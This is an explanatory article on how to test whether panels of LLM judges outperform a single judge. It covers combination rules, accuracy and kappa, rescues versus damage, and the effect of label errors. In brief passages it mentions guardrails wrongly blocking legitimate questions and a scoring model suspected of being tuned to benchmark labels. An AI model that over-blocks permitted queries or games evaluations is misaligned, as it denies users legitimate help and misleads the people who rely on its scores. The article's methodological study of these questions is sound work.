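# Evidence standards for claiming that several LLM judges are more reliable than one

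## What a panel of judges is and what "more reliable" can mean

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instructed to grade, label or compare text, usually written by another model. Developers use judges because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether a summary misleads, and human experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes model-based graders as flexible and scalable, but also as varying from run to run and needing calibration against human graders.

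A panel is a group of two or more judges, called members, with a fixed rule that combines their verdicts into one. Teams that use panels often say a panel is more reliable than a single judge. Whether that is true depends on the judges' task, how the rule works, and which of several meanings of "reliable" the team intends.

### What a judge does

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that popularised panels, describes three formats in which judges work. In single-point scoring, the judge rates one answer on its own merits. For example, under one prompt printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 that reflects helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. In reference-based scoring, the judge also receives a correct answer, or a list of facts, to check against.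 In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Researchers commonly run each pair in both orders because many judges favour the answer in a particular position.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of checking an answer against a reference. A user submits a photograph of a locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. Human annotators had listed two essential facts: the engine is number 2203 of the Sonora-Baja California railway, and it was introduced in 1949. The model under test got the railway and number right but dated the locomotive's model line to 1939 and the engine itself to 1945. The judge credited one of the two facts and recorded a contradiction, which was enough to make the answer count as inaccurate.

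A guardrail is a judge whose verdict blocks or allows content. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, an input filter. If the guardrail classifies a query as unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal and the query never reaches the main model. Guardrails can also check a model's reasoning and final response, and *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrails on both of these as well as on users' prompts. A guardrail's mistakes take effect at once, either letting harmful content through or blocking a legitimate question.

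### How a panel reaches one verdict

The documentation of Microsoft's *Grader*, a panel tool for testing AI agents, shows how a panel usually works. Every judge receives the same record of the agent's work, instructions and rubric, and returns its own score. The software then combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. In Microsoft's example, the agent must explain binary search in three sentences. Two judges give 0.80, and a third gives 0.60 because the explanation omits that the input must be sorted. The average is 0.73, which is above the default threshold of 0.5.

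Averaging is only one possible combination rule. Majority vote flags an item as bad when more than half the members flag it. Any-flag needs a single member, and unanimity needs all of them. Suppose three judges give two answers a score for harmfulness, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Majority | Any-flag | Unanimity |
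|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | flag (0.55) | pass | flag | pass |
| Answer Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | pass (0.43) | flag | flag | pass |

Each rule produces a different pair of verdicts from the same six scores. With averaging, one very confident judge can produce a favorable verdict for Answer X, while majority vote ignores how confident each judge is.

Papers differ in what they call these rules and in whether they count votes to flag or votes to pass. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detectors, uses "minority" for any-flag and "consensus" for unanimity. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tests a "unanimous" rule under which a proof passes only if all three judges pass it. Since a single objection is enough to fail the proof, this is an any-flag rule. The threshold can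 also fall between any-flag and unanimity. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' Python programs and got their best voting result when any four judges could veto an item.

A rule also has to handle judges that return nothing usable. Microsoft's tool drops a failed judge and combines the rest. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, is stricter. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, it leaves an item unscored unless more than half of the original panel agrees on a verdict. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing at first. Repairing most of them cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8% to 4.8% when estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. Anyone reporting a panel's results should therefore report how it treats missing votes.

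### Four meanings of "more reliable"

A team that calls its panel more reliable may mean that the panel returns the same verdict when someone repeats the judging, or that more of its verdicts match the reference label (the verdict the study treats as correct). It may also mean that the panel makes fewer errors of the more serious kind, such as missing harmful content, or that it produces more accurate scores or rankings of the systems under test. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

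Repeatability is the easiest kind of reliability to measure, because it needs no reference labels. UK AISI warns that graders usually run with some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. Combining judges can reduce this variation. Grayzel ran three judges four times on 200 proofs. The accuracy of the less stable single judges had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across runs, compared with 0.9 points for a rule that passed a proof only if all three judges did.

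But a judge can repeat itself perfectly and be wrong. Here are two invented judges, each run twice on four items:

| Item | Reference label | Judge A, run 1 | Judge A, run 2 | Judge B, run 1 | Judge B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | acceptable | acceptable | bad | bad |
| 2 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 3 | bad | acceptable | acceptable | bad | acceptable |
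| 4 | acceptable | bad | bad | acceptable | acceptable |

Judge A is more consistent than Judge B but less accurate. Judge A gives the same verdicts in every run, and only one in four is correct. Judge B's verdict on item 3 changes between runs, but it gets three items right even in its worse run.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a real example of Judge A in the small model Qwen 3 8B. It scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. Yet when it saw pairs of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge unaffected by position would choose each position equally often. A judge can also be stable because it overlooks changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that should not matter and change it after an edit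 that should. Judges selected for steadiness scored 0.945 on keeping their verdict and 0.319 on changing it.

A version of this mistake is to treat agreement among a panel's judges as a sign that they are right. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) cites high agreement between its three judges as support for treating their majority verdict as "a stable measurement". The measurement may be stable without being correct. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the humans agreed so little, their average is an unreliable standard, and the weak correlations may not be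 due entirely to errors by the judges. The judges' agreement with one another doesn't show whether their scores are right.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The other claims need reference labels and some arithmetic. Suppose a judge screens 200 items, of which 40 are truly bad:

| | Truly bad | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 144 | 156 |
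| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label, here (28 + 144) / 200, or 86%. Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the judge flags, 28 of 40, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, 16 of 160, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 90%.

Accuracy flatters a judge when one label dominates. A "judge" that passed everything would score 80% on these items without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

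κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 22% of items, and 20% are bad according to the reference labels. By chance, the two would agree on "bad" 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4% of the time and on "acceptable" 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 66.8%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Grayzel reports a similar baseline, in which failing every proof in the 200-proof sample gives 71.5% accuracy and a kappa of 0.

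A report that gives both raw agreement and kappa should compute them on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of roughly one third, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out items that humans called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them.

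### Costly errors and final scores

A single accuracy figure can also hide which errors a judge makes. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught under 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge at those two limits would be about 91% accurate while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback. (The paper counts "valid" as the positive class, so its "true negative rate" is sensitivity as defined above.) In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. Whether that makes it a good guardrail depends on how harmful a missed query is compared with a needless refusal.

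A judge that agrees with humans on most single answers can still misscore whole systems. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had thirteen judge models mark nine language models' answers to trivia questions. Some judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points off the human one, because their errors were mostly in one direction. Conversely, a simple program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response was often wrong on single answers, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.99) because it was about equally wrong for each model.

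These claims can favor different rules for the same panel. Grayzel had three judges grade 1,000 proofs. The published rates imply that majority vote passed about 107 of the 659 proofs that humans had failed, and failed about 30 of the 341 that humans had passed. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a proof, the panel passed only about 45 bad proofs but failed about 76 good ones. Overall accuracy was 86.3% for majority vote and 87.9% for the stricter rule, a difference small enough to be chance. Majority vote, using the median of the three scores, tracked the humans' graded marks better. The stricter rule is therefore better for a team that must not accept false proofs, while majority vote is better for a team that wants to rank proofs by quality.

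### Why people expect panels to help

Panels are appealing largely because they might offset the biases of individual judges. A judge may prefer answers from its own model family, which is a problem when a benchmark uses one vendor's judge to score that vendor's own models. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore scored its FACTS Grounding benchmark with three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Judges also differ in strictness. Grayzel combined a lenient model with a harsh one, hoping that a majority vote would balance them.

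The case for using several judges draws on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, the majority of a larger jury is more often right. Independence is doubtful for language models because they tend to fail on the same items, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a jury will be more accurate than its best juror. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that when votes count equally, two weaker models can overrule the strongest.

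Whether a panel is more reliable than a single judge can depend on which single judge it is compared with. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus with a kappa of 0.74. Alone, Kimi reached 0.56, Qwen 0.68 and Gemini 0.75. The panel therefore beat the average of its members by 0.08 but fell 0.01 short of Gemini, its best member.

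The claim is about the difference between the panel's result and that of a named single judge, on the same items and against the same reference labels. What that difference means depends on where the items and labels came from, how the single judge was chosen, and what the panel and the judge each cost to run. Its size depends on how often the panel's members err together and on which errors count. A difference in verdicts matters to people who use the final scores only if it is larger than chance would produce and changes those scores.

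## What examples can show and what only a benchmark can show

Teams often argue for a panel by citing a case in which it caught an error that a single judge missed. Such a case proves that this can happen, and it may reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to test for. It can't show how often the panel catches such errors, how many new errors it makes elsewhere, or whether it is more accurate overall.

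One case is enough to show that something is possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about tests in which people try to get harmful output from a model. If a tester gets the output and can reproduce it, the model can produce it, however many earlier attempts failed. Failed attempts can't show that the model is unable to produce it, because a model that rarely produces harmful output also passes most tests. Similarly, one reproducible case in which a panel corrects a single judge's error shows that a panel can help, which few people dispute. "More reliable" is a claim about rates, so a team also needs the results on all the other items to support it.

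### Rescues and damage

Suppose a team scores a single judge and a panel on the same 1,000 answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge right | 850 | 50 |
| Single judge wrong | 40 | 60 |

Of the 1,000 items, the panel got 40 right that the judge got wrong (rescues) and got 50 wrong that the judge got right (damage). The panel's gain is rescues minus damage, divided by the number of items: (40 − 50) / 1,000, or −1 percentage point. The judge is 90% accurate and the panel 89%. The team could still fill a report with 40 true examples of the panel correcting the judge.

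The same thing happens when a team picks items because the single judge failed on them. On the 100 answers that the judge got wrong, the panel scores 40% and the judge 0%. The panel can't turn a correct verdict into a wrong one on these items, because the judge got them all wrong. A team can build such a test set without meaning to, if it collects complaints about its current judge and then tries a panel on them.

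Even a set like this doesn't guarantee many rescues. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined LLM judges' verdicts on items that a judge named Jev had confidently gotten wrong. Across three test conditions, 242 to 245 of the 252 LLM verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Voting can also reduce accuracy when all the votes come from one judge. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B checked the work of coding agents against a list of criteria, up to nine times per criterion. On criteria where the model was usually right, majority voting brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the 19.8% of criteria where it was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0% with nine. The study sorted the criteria using the same nine votes, so the 0% was guaranteed. Even so, majority voting does move each verdict towards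 the judge's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Adding a weaker model to a stronger one creates more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Ali (2026) derives this for two models in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. If r is the share of items that only the weaker model gets right, and d is the share that only the stronger one gets right, then the stronger model's lead in accuracy is d − r, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If one judge is 90% accurate and the other 80%, d must be 10 points larger than r, for example 15% against 5%.

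A combination can still help if it rescues more items than it damages. In Ali's set-up, each model answers many times, so a firm majority from one can outweigh a split vote from the other. With r at 5% and d at 15%, the vote helps only if it turns rescue opportunities into rescues at more than three times the rate at which it turns damage opportunities into damage. (This ignores the rare items on which pooling changes the result even though both models were right or both were wrong.) A few rescued items are not enough to estimate either rate.

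### How often a majority beats its best member

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, counted rescues and damage for every possible group of three models on three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. MuSiQue asks for short written answers that combine facts from several paragraphs. Kim compared each group's majority vote with the group's most accurate member on the same questions:

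| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Groups where some member was right on a question the best got wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Groups where the majority beat the best member | 404 (9.95%) | 72 (4.68%) | 7 (0.61%) |
| Average gain over the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
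| Average damage divided by average rescues | 2.72 | 3.30 | 3.93 |

Every group, including the large majority that voting made worse, could therefore have supplied an example of one model catching another's mistake. Readers can't use such an example to distinguish good panels from bad ones.

The last two rows of the table imply that the average group on MMLU-Pro rescued about 2.2 of every 100 questions and damaged about 5.9. A majority can rescue a question the best member got wrong only if both other members get it right. That happens less often than both being wrong on a question the best member gets right. Choosing the best member on half the questions and testing on the other half raised the shares of winning groups, but only to about 16%, 13% and 3%.

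These models answered questions and did not judge other models' answers, so the percentages may not carry over to panels of judges. The groups were also arbitrary. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 49% to 85% across the 30 models, and few teams would let two of the weakest outvote one of the strongest. The groups also overlap. Each of the 30 models belongs to 406 of them, so a few unusual models can shift the percentages. On MuSiQue, Kim counted a vote as correct when at least two members were correct, even if they worded their answers differently. A vote on the answers themselves beat the best member in only 3 of 1,140 groups.

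The arithmetic does carry over to judges, because it depends only on which members were right on each item. For a panel of three with majority vote, Kim gives an exact identity:

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

The gain in accuracy from a three-member majority vote over its best member is 1 − 3D + 2F − B. B is the best member's accuracy, D is the share of items that two members both get wrong, averaged over the three possible pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. The majority is wrong whenever at least two members are wrong. Summing the shares for the three pairs gives 3D, which counts an item three times if all three members get it wrong. Subtracting 2F counts each of those items once, so the majority's error rate is 3D − 2F and its accuracy is 1 − 3D + 2F.

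Consider two invented trios whose members are all 80% accurate. In the first, D is 0.10 and F is 0.07, so the gain is 1 − 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.04. In the second, D is 0.14 and F is 0.08, so the gain is 1 − 0.80 − 0.42 + 0.16 = −0.06. If each pair shares errors equally often, 100 items divide as follows. All members are equally accurate, so any of them can serve as the best:

| Items out of 100 | First trio | Second trio |
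|---|---|---|
| Best member wrong, at least one other right | 13 | 12 |
| Best member wrong, both others right (rescue) | 7 | 0 |
| Best member right, both others wrong (damage) | 3 | 6 |
| Majority right | 84 | 74 |

The first trio gains 4 points and the second loses 6, although items on which the best member is wrong and another is right are nearly as common in both. A team that looked only for such items would find the two trios almost equally promising. In the second trio, however, at least one other member is wrong whenever the best member is, so the majority never corrects the best member's errors.

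Choosing models that look diverse doesn't reliably identify the good trios either. Kim tested five measures of diversity. One of them, the share of items that at least one member of a pair gets wrong, closely tracked the members' average error rate (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), so a high score mostly meant that the members were weak. Groups with higher scores on this measure gained less on all three benchmarks. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the average member, the results depended on the measure and the benchmark. Groups that shared more errors still tended to gain less, but the identity makes some of that relationship inevitable, and the relationship was too uncertain to establish on MuSiQue.

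Other studies also found a wide gap between a group's potential accuracy and its actual accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a system that picks one of its members' answers can beat its best member by at most the share of items that the best member gets wrong minus the share that every member gets wrong. For 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks, that limit was 4.4 points. Chen tried four routers, which are programs that choose which model should answer each question. The best one achieved 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero.

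The closest counterpart for judges is *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026). It tested small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems, and checked their verdicts by program. It also tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five most accurate judges. Each judge and panel gave 64,824 verdicts. The panels' accuracies ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, reached 89.55%. The best panel therefore beat the best judge by only 0.06 percentage points, which could be chance, even though the panels' members were strong and similarly accurate.

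Laddha and colleagues also let judges read and criticise one another's verdicts before deciding. No debate was more accurate than its strongest member working alone. Their explanation is that a judge who is confident but wrong can talk another judge out of a correct verdict. A transcript in which the discussion fixes an error would be persuasive, even though debate lowered accuracy in these tests.

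### What makes a test systematic

Using a benchmark doesn't by itself solve the problem of selection. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 12.3% used only items from easily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used random sampling at least in part, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it doesn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

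A systematic test of a panel starts with a stated population, such as every answer that a support chatbot gave in October. The team then draws items by a rule that it fixes before any judge sees them. It can sample rare types more heavily, as long as it reports the proportions and adjusts for them. Drawing only items on which the judges disagree is a poor substitute, because it leaves out the items that all of them get wrong and makes the judges look more or less accurate than they are in use.

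Kim drew 500 questions from the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro's test set with a published random seed, so anyone can draw the same sample. But the main analysis kept only the 453 questions on which every model gave a readable answer, and models did about 19 points better on these than on the ones left out. When Kim instead scored each trio on all the questions its three members had answered, the share of winning trios fell from 9.95% to 7.78%. Panels of judges raise the same problem when a member refuses an item or returns an unreadable verdict, because dropping those items changes the population, usually towards easier cases.

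The team also has to count every result, including those from panels it abandoned. Kim's MMLU-Pro data contain 404 trios that beat their best member. Someone who tried trios until one won, and then reported only that one, would be reporting a real result, but this kind of search nearly always finds a winner. Laddha and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the range for all ten panels as well as the best. Writing the plan down in advance also helps. Chen registered the plan for the first 15 models before running it, and later widened the study to 67. For a panel, the plan would name the members, their prompts, the combination rule, the single judge for comparison and the main measure.

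Other people can check the count only if they have the code and the individual verdicts. Ali released every vote, including abstentions. Norman and colleagues plan to release about 541,000 judgments with each judge's verdict, reasoning and raw response, so others can recompute the results or apply a different combination rule. A table of final accuracies wouldn't allow this, because it doesn't show which judges were wrong on the same items.

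Keeping the raw responses also lets researchers correct their mistakes. Chen found that a program for reading models' answers had misread long ones, changing one model's accuracy by 26 points, and regraded all the stored responses at no extra cost. Kim had a similar problem with an earlier TruthfulQA test. It had put every correct option in position A, and the program reading the answers sometimes recorded an A that the model hadn't chosen. Only 1.1% of the raw responses survived, so Kim discarded the results and ran a new test with the options in random order.

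### What a clean record on a few cases can rule out

People who test a panel on a small set of cases often report that it made no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well for more than about 30 cases.

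After 50 clean cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and the rule gives 300. Suppose a panel makes three rescues and does no damage on 40 randomly chosen items. Its observed gain is 7.5 points, but its true damage rate could also be as high as 3/40, or 7.5%. A test that compares the two counts directly would use the data better. A trio with the average damage rate in Kim's MMLU-Pro data, about 5.9%, would have about a 30% chance of showing no damage on 20 random questions.

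The n in the formula is the number of cases in which the error could have happened. If a team tests a guardrail on 50 queries, of which 10 are harmful, n for missed harm is 10. Even if the guardrail catches all 10, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26% (calculated exactly, because the formula is too rough for 10 cases). The formula doesn't apply if the team chose the cases because the panel handled them well.

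The medical methods review *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study records no harms, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Teams can easily miss the damage a panel of LLM judges does. If reviewers read only the items the panel flags, they will find its false alarms but not the harmful items that it passes and the single judge it replaced would have caught.

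### Where examples are useful

Examples are good for forming hypotheses and explaining errors. *LLM Evaluation* (Raja, 2026), a case report by a software developer, uses them this way. Raja had two LLM judges check articles and code before release. One read only the finished page, as a customer would, and the other also had the source files and logs. The first judge passed an article that described a "machine-wide cap" on coding agents. The second read the program and objected that it set a threshold for launching new background agents, which is weaker than a cap, so Raja changed the word.

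The report covers about 140 review records and states that it describes "one pipeline, not a benchmark", has no human labels and doesn't measure either judge's accuracy. It does explain the error. A judge that never sees the program can't tell that a page misdescribes it. But the two judges had different information, so the case doesn't show that two judges are better than one. A single judge with the page and the source files might have caught the same mistake. To find out, a team could run that judge and the pair on the same random sample of articles, have people label the errors, and count the wrong objections as well as the correct ones.

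*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, also avoids drawing a firm conclusion from a small count. Under one set-up, 6 of 72 responses failed a basic safety standard, compared with 1 of 72 from the unmodified model. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval (−0.6 to 15.7) includes zero. The paper reports the counts as "hypothesis-generating" and does not claim that the set-up is less safe.

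A team that has scored a panel and a single judge on a proper sample can print a few randomly chosen examples beside the totals, some where only the panel was right and some where only the single judge was right. The second kind is often more useful to the team, because it may show that two panel members misread the same instruction or lack the same information, which a better prompt could fix without adding another judge.

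## The labels that judges are scored against

The reference label determines whether a changed verdict counts as a rescue or as damage. If the label is wrong, a panel loses a point for correcting a single judge's mistake. Reference labels come from people or from automatic checks, and the two sources differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

### Agreement among judges

A team without labels might treat the majority verdict of its three-judge panel as the truth. The panel then scores 100% by definition, and a judge that is right when the other two are wrong is marked as incorrect.

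Judges can also share a mistake, as with the LLM judges that repeated Jev's wrong answers. In the same study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges rated seven sets of items on ordered scales. On all seven, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Measured by a version of kappa that gives more weight to large differences, agreement on a set of assistant replies was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the labels. For essays by language learners, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18.

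Some of that gap may come from the labels. Each label was the raters' average rounded to the nearest level, and the study rounded up the 46.8% of essay averages that fell exactly halfway between two levels. A judge that chose the lower level therefore counted as wrong, although it was as close to the raters' average as a judge that chose the higher one. On six of the seven sets, all the LLM judges rated lower than the humans on average, so rounding up can make them all count as wrong on the same item.

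In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model judged other models' answers in place of an answer key. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Agreement among models is still useful for finding labels to recheck. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag items on which stronger models were less likely to match the reference answer. A language model, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no clear right answer, compared with 3% of the others. These figures therefore partly measure agreement among models too.

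People should check flagged items before anyone changes a label. If they recheck only the labels that the panel disagrees with, every correction raises the panel's score. A fairer audit covers items where either the panel or the single judge disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of the rest. It also hides from reviewers which judge gave which verdict.

### Labels from people

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*). For items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, people read a short passage and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For items from a third, αNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations for a change of events. The items already had labels, so ChaosNLI shows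 how far a label from a few raters can differ from the judgments of a hundred.

A single rater is the cheapest source of labels, but even careful raters make mistakes. Workers who had passed Nie and colleagues' screening were right about 92% of the time on items where over 95% of people agreed. Each of the old αNLI labels came from one person, and the majority of new raters disagreed with 10.6% of them. With one label per item, a team also can't tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion.

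Using the majority label from several raters removes many slips. If three raters are each right 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time, at three times the cost. A majority doesn't correct a misreading of the instructions that the raters share, and it doesn't show how close the vote was. Nie and colleagues collected new labels for SNLI and MNLI items chosen because only three of five earlier raters had agreed on them. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Even if no other label would change, the changed labels are 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets from which they drew the items.

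One of these items describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original raters said it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said it did not. Another item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement to judge is that the person is falling to safety. The new raters split 50 to 50 between two labels.

Keeping the full spread of answers preserves this information but costs more. Nie and colleagues paid workers up to 50 cents to label ten items. At that rate, 100 labels on one item cost about $5, compared with 15 cents for three labels. They also had to separate disagreement from carelessness, so they screened workers and made about one item in ten a hidden check with a known answer. Nearly 40% of workers failed the screening for the SNLI and MNLI tasks.

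The spread describes only the people who took part, and a large group's ratings can hide those of a small one. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models matched the whole pool of raters well enough to stand in for one rater, but only one of the four did so within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race.

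Experts know more, but they also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) assembled data in which pairs of experts gave the same label 66% of the time when comparing chatbot conversations and 69% of the time when assessing emotional support for queer teenagers. A team can often get only one expert, whose labels would not show this disagreement.

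### Labels from automatic checks

Objective checks, such as running code against tests or comparing a number with an answer key, take almost no effort per item once someone has written them. They measure only what they check, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out.

Land and Bikel found this kind of fault most often. Some labels ranked a response higher because it met a formal requirement, although the other response did more of what the user wanted. Others came from older automatic judges. One such label ranks higher an answer about business etiquette in Japan that says women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Mistakes are also copied from one benchmark to another. For example, errors in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reappear in benchmarks that reuse its items.

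Automatic labels can also be wrong mostly in one direction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several automatic methods with human labels of factual correctness. A strict check of logical implication mostly raised false alarms, while ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording, mostly missed errors. The same judge could therefore seem too lenient when scored against the strict check and too harsh when scored against ROUGE-L.

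### What wrong labels do to the results

Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no items and err independently. Now suppose that 50 of the labels, or 5%, are wrong at random:

| | 950 correct labels | 50 wrong labels | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A counts as right | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Judge A counts as wrong | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Both judges count as wrong | 9.5 | 40.5 | 50 |

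Each judge's measured accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. On the mislabelled items, correct judgments are marked wrong, and since both judges are usually right, both are usually marked wrong together. Two judges with independent 14% error rates would both be wrong on about 20 items, but these two are both marked wrong on 50. Their measured error correlation is 0.25, although the true one is 0.

Label errors affect estimates of how many independent votes a panel is worth. The usual formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. If label errors alone raised the measured ρ to 0.25, nine independent judges would look like three. Results such as those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* therefore depend on the labels as well as the judges.

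The faulty labels reduce the panel's measured gain much less. A majority of three such judges is 97.2% accurate, 7.2 points more than one judge. The panel scores 92.5% against the faulty labels and the single judge scores 86%, so the measured gain is 6.5 points. In general, if a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain times (1 − 2e). Random errors therefore shrink a difference but don't reverse it, as long as e is below one half.

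Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of a panel and a single judge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong because the raters mistook longer answers for better ones. A panel with the same bias gets all 50 of those items wrong and 880 of the 1,000 right. A single judge without the bias gets all 50 right and 900 right overall. When both are scored against the labels, the panel gets credit for its 50 mistakes and scores 93%, while the judge is marked wrong on 50 items it got right and scores 85%. The panel appears to be 8 percentage points more accurate than the judge when it is actually 2 points less accurate.

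A judge can score well against real labels without assessing the answers well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer. On one set of long answers, the rule matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no judge did significantly better. A judge could therefore have scored about as well as the others by recognising ChatGPT's style. Land and Bikel found that one scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them.

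### How many people 32 judges are worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They calculated the panel's worth in three ways:

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in matching the spread of human answers (in people) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Diversity of the judges' deviations from that spread (in people) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
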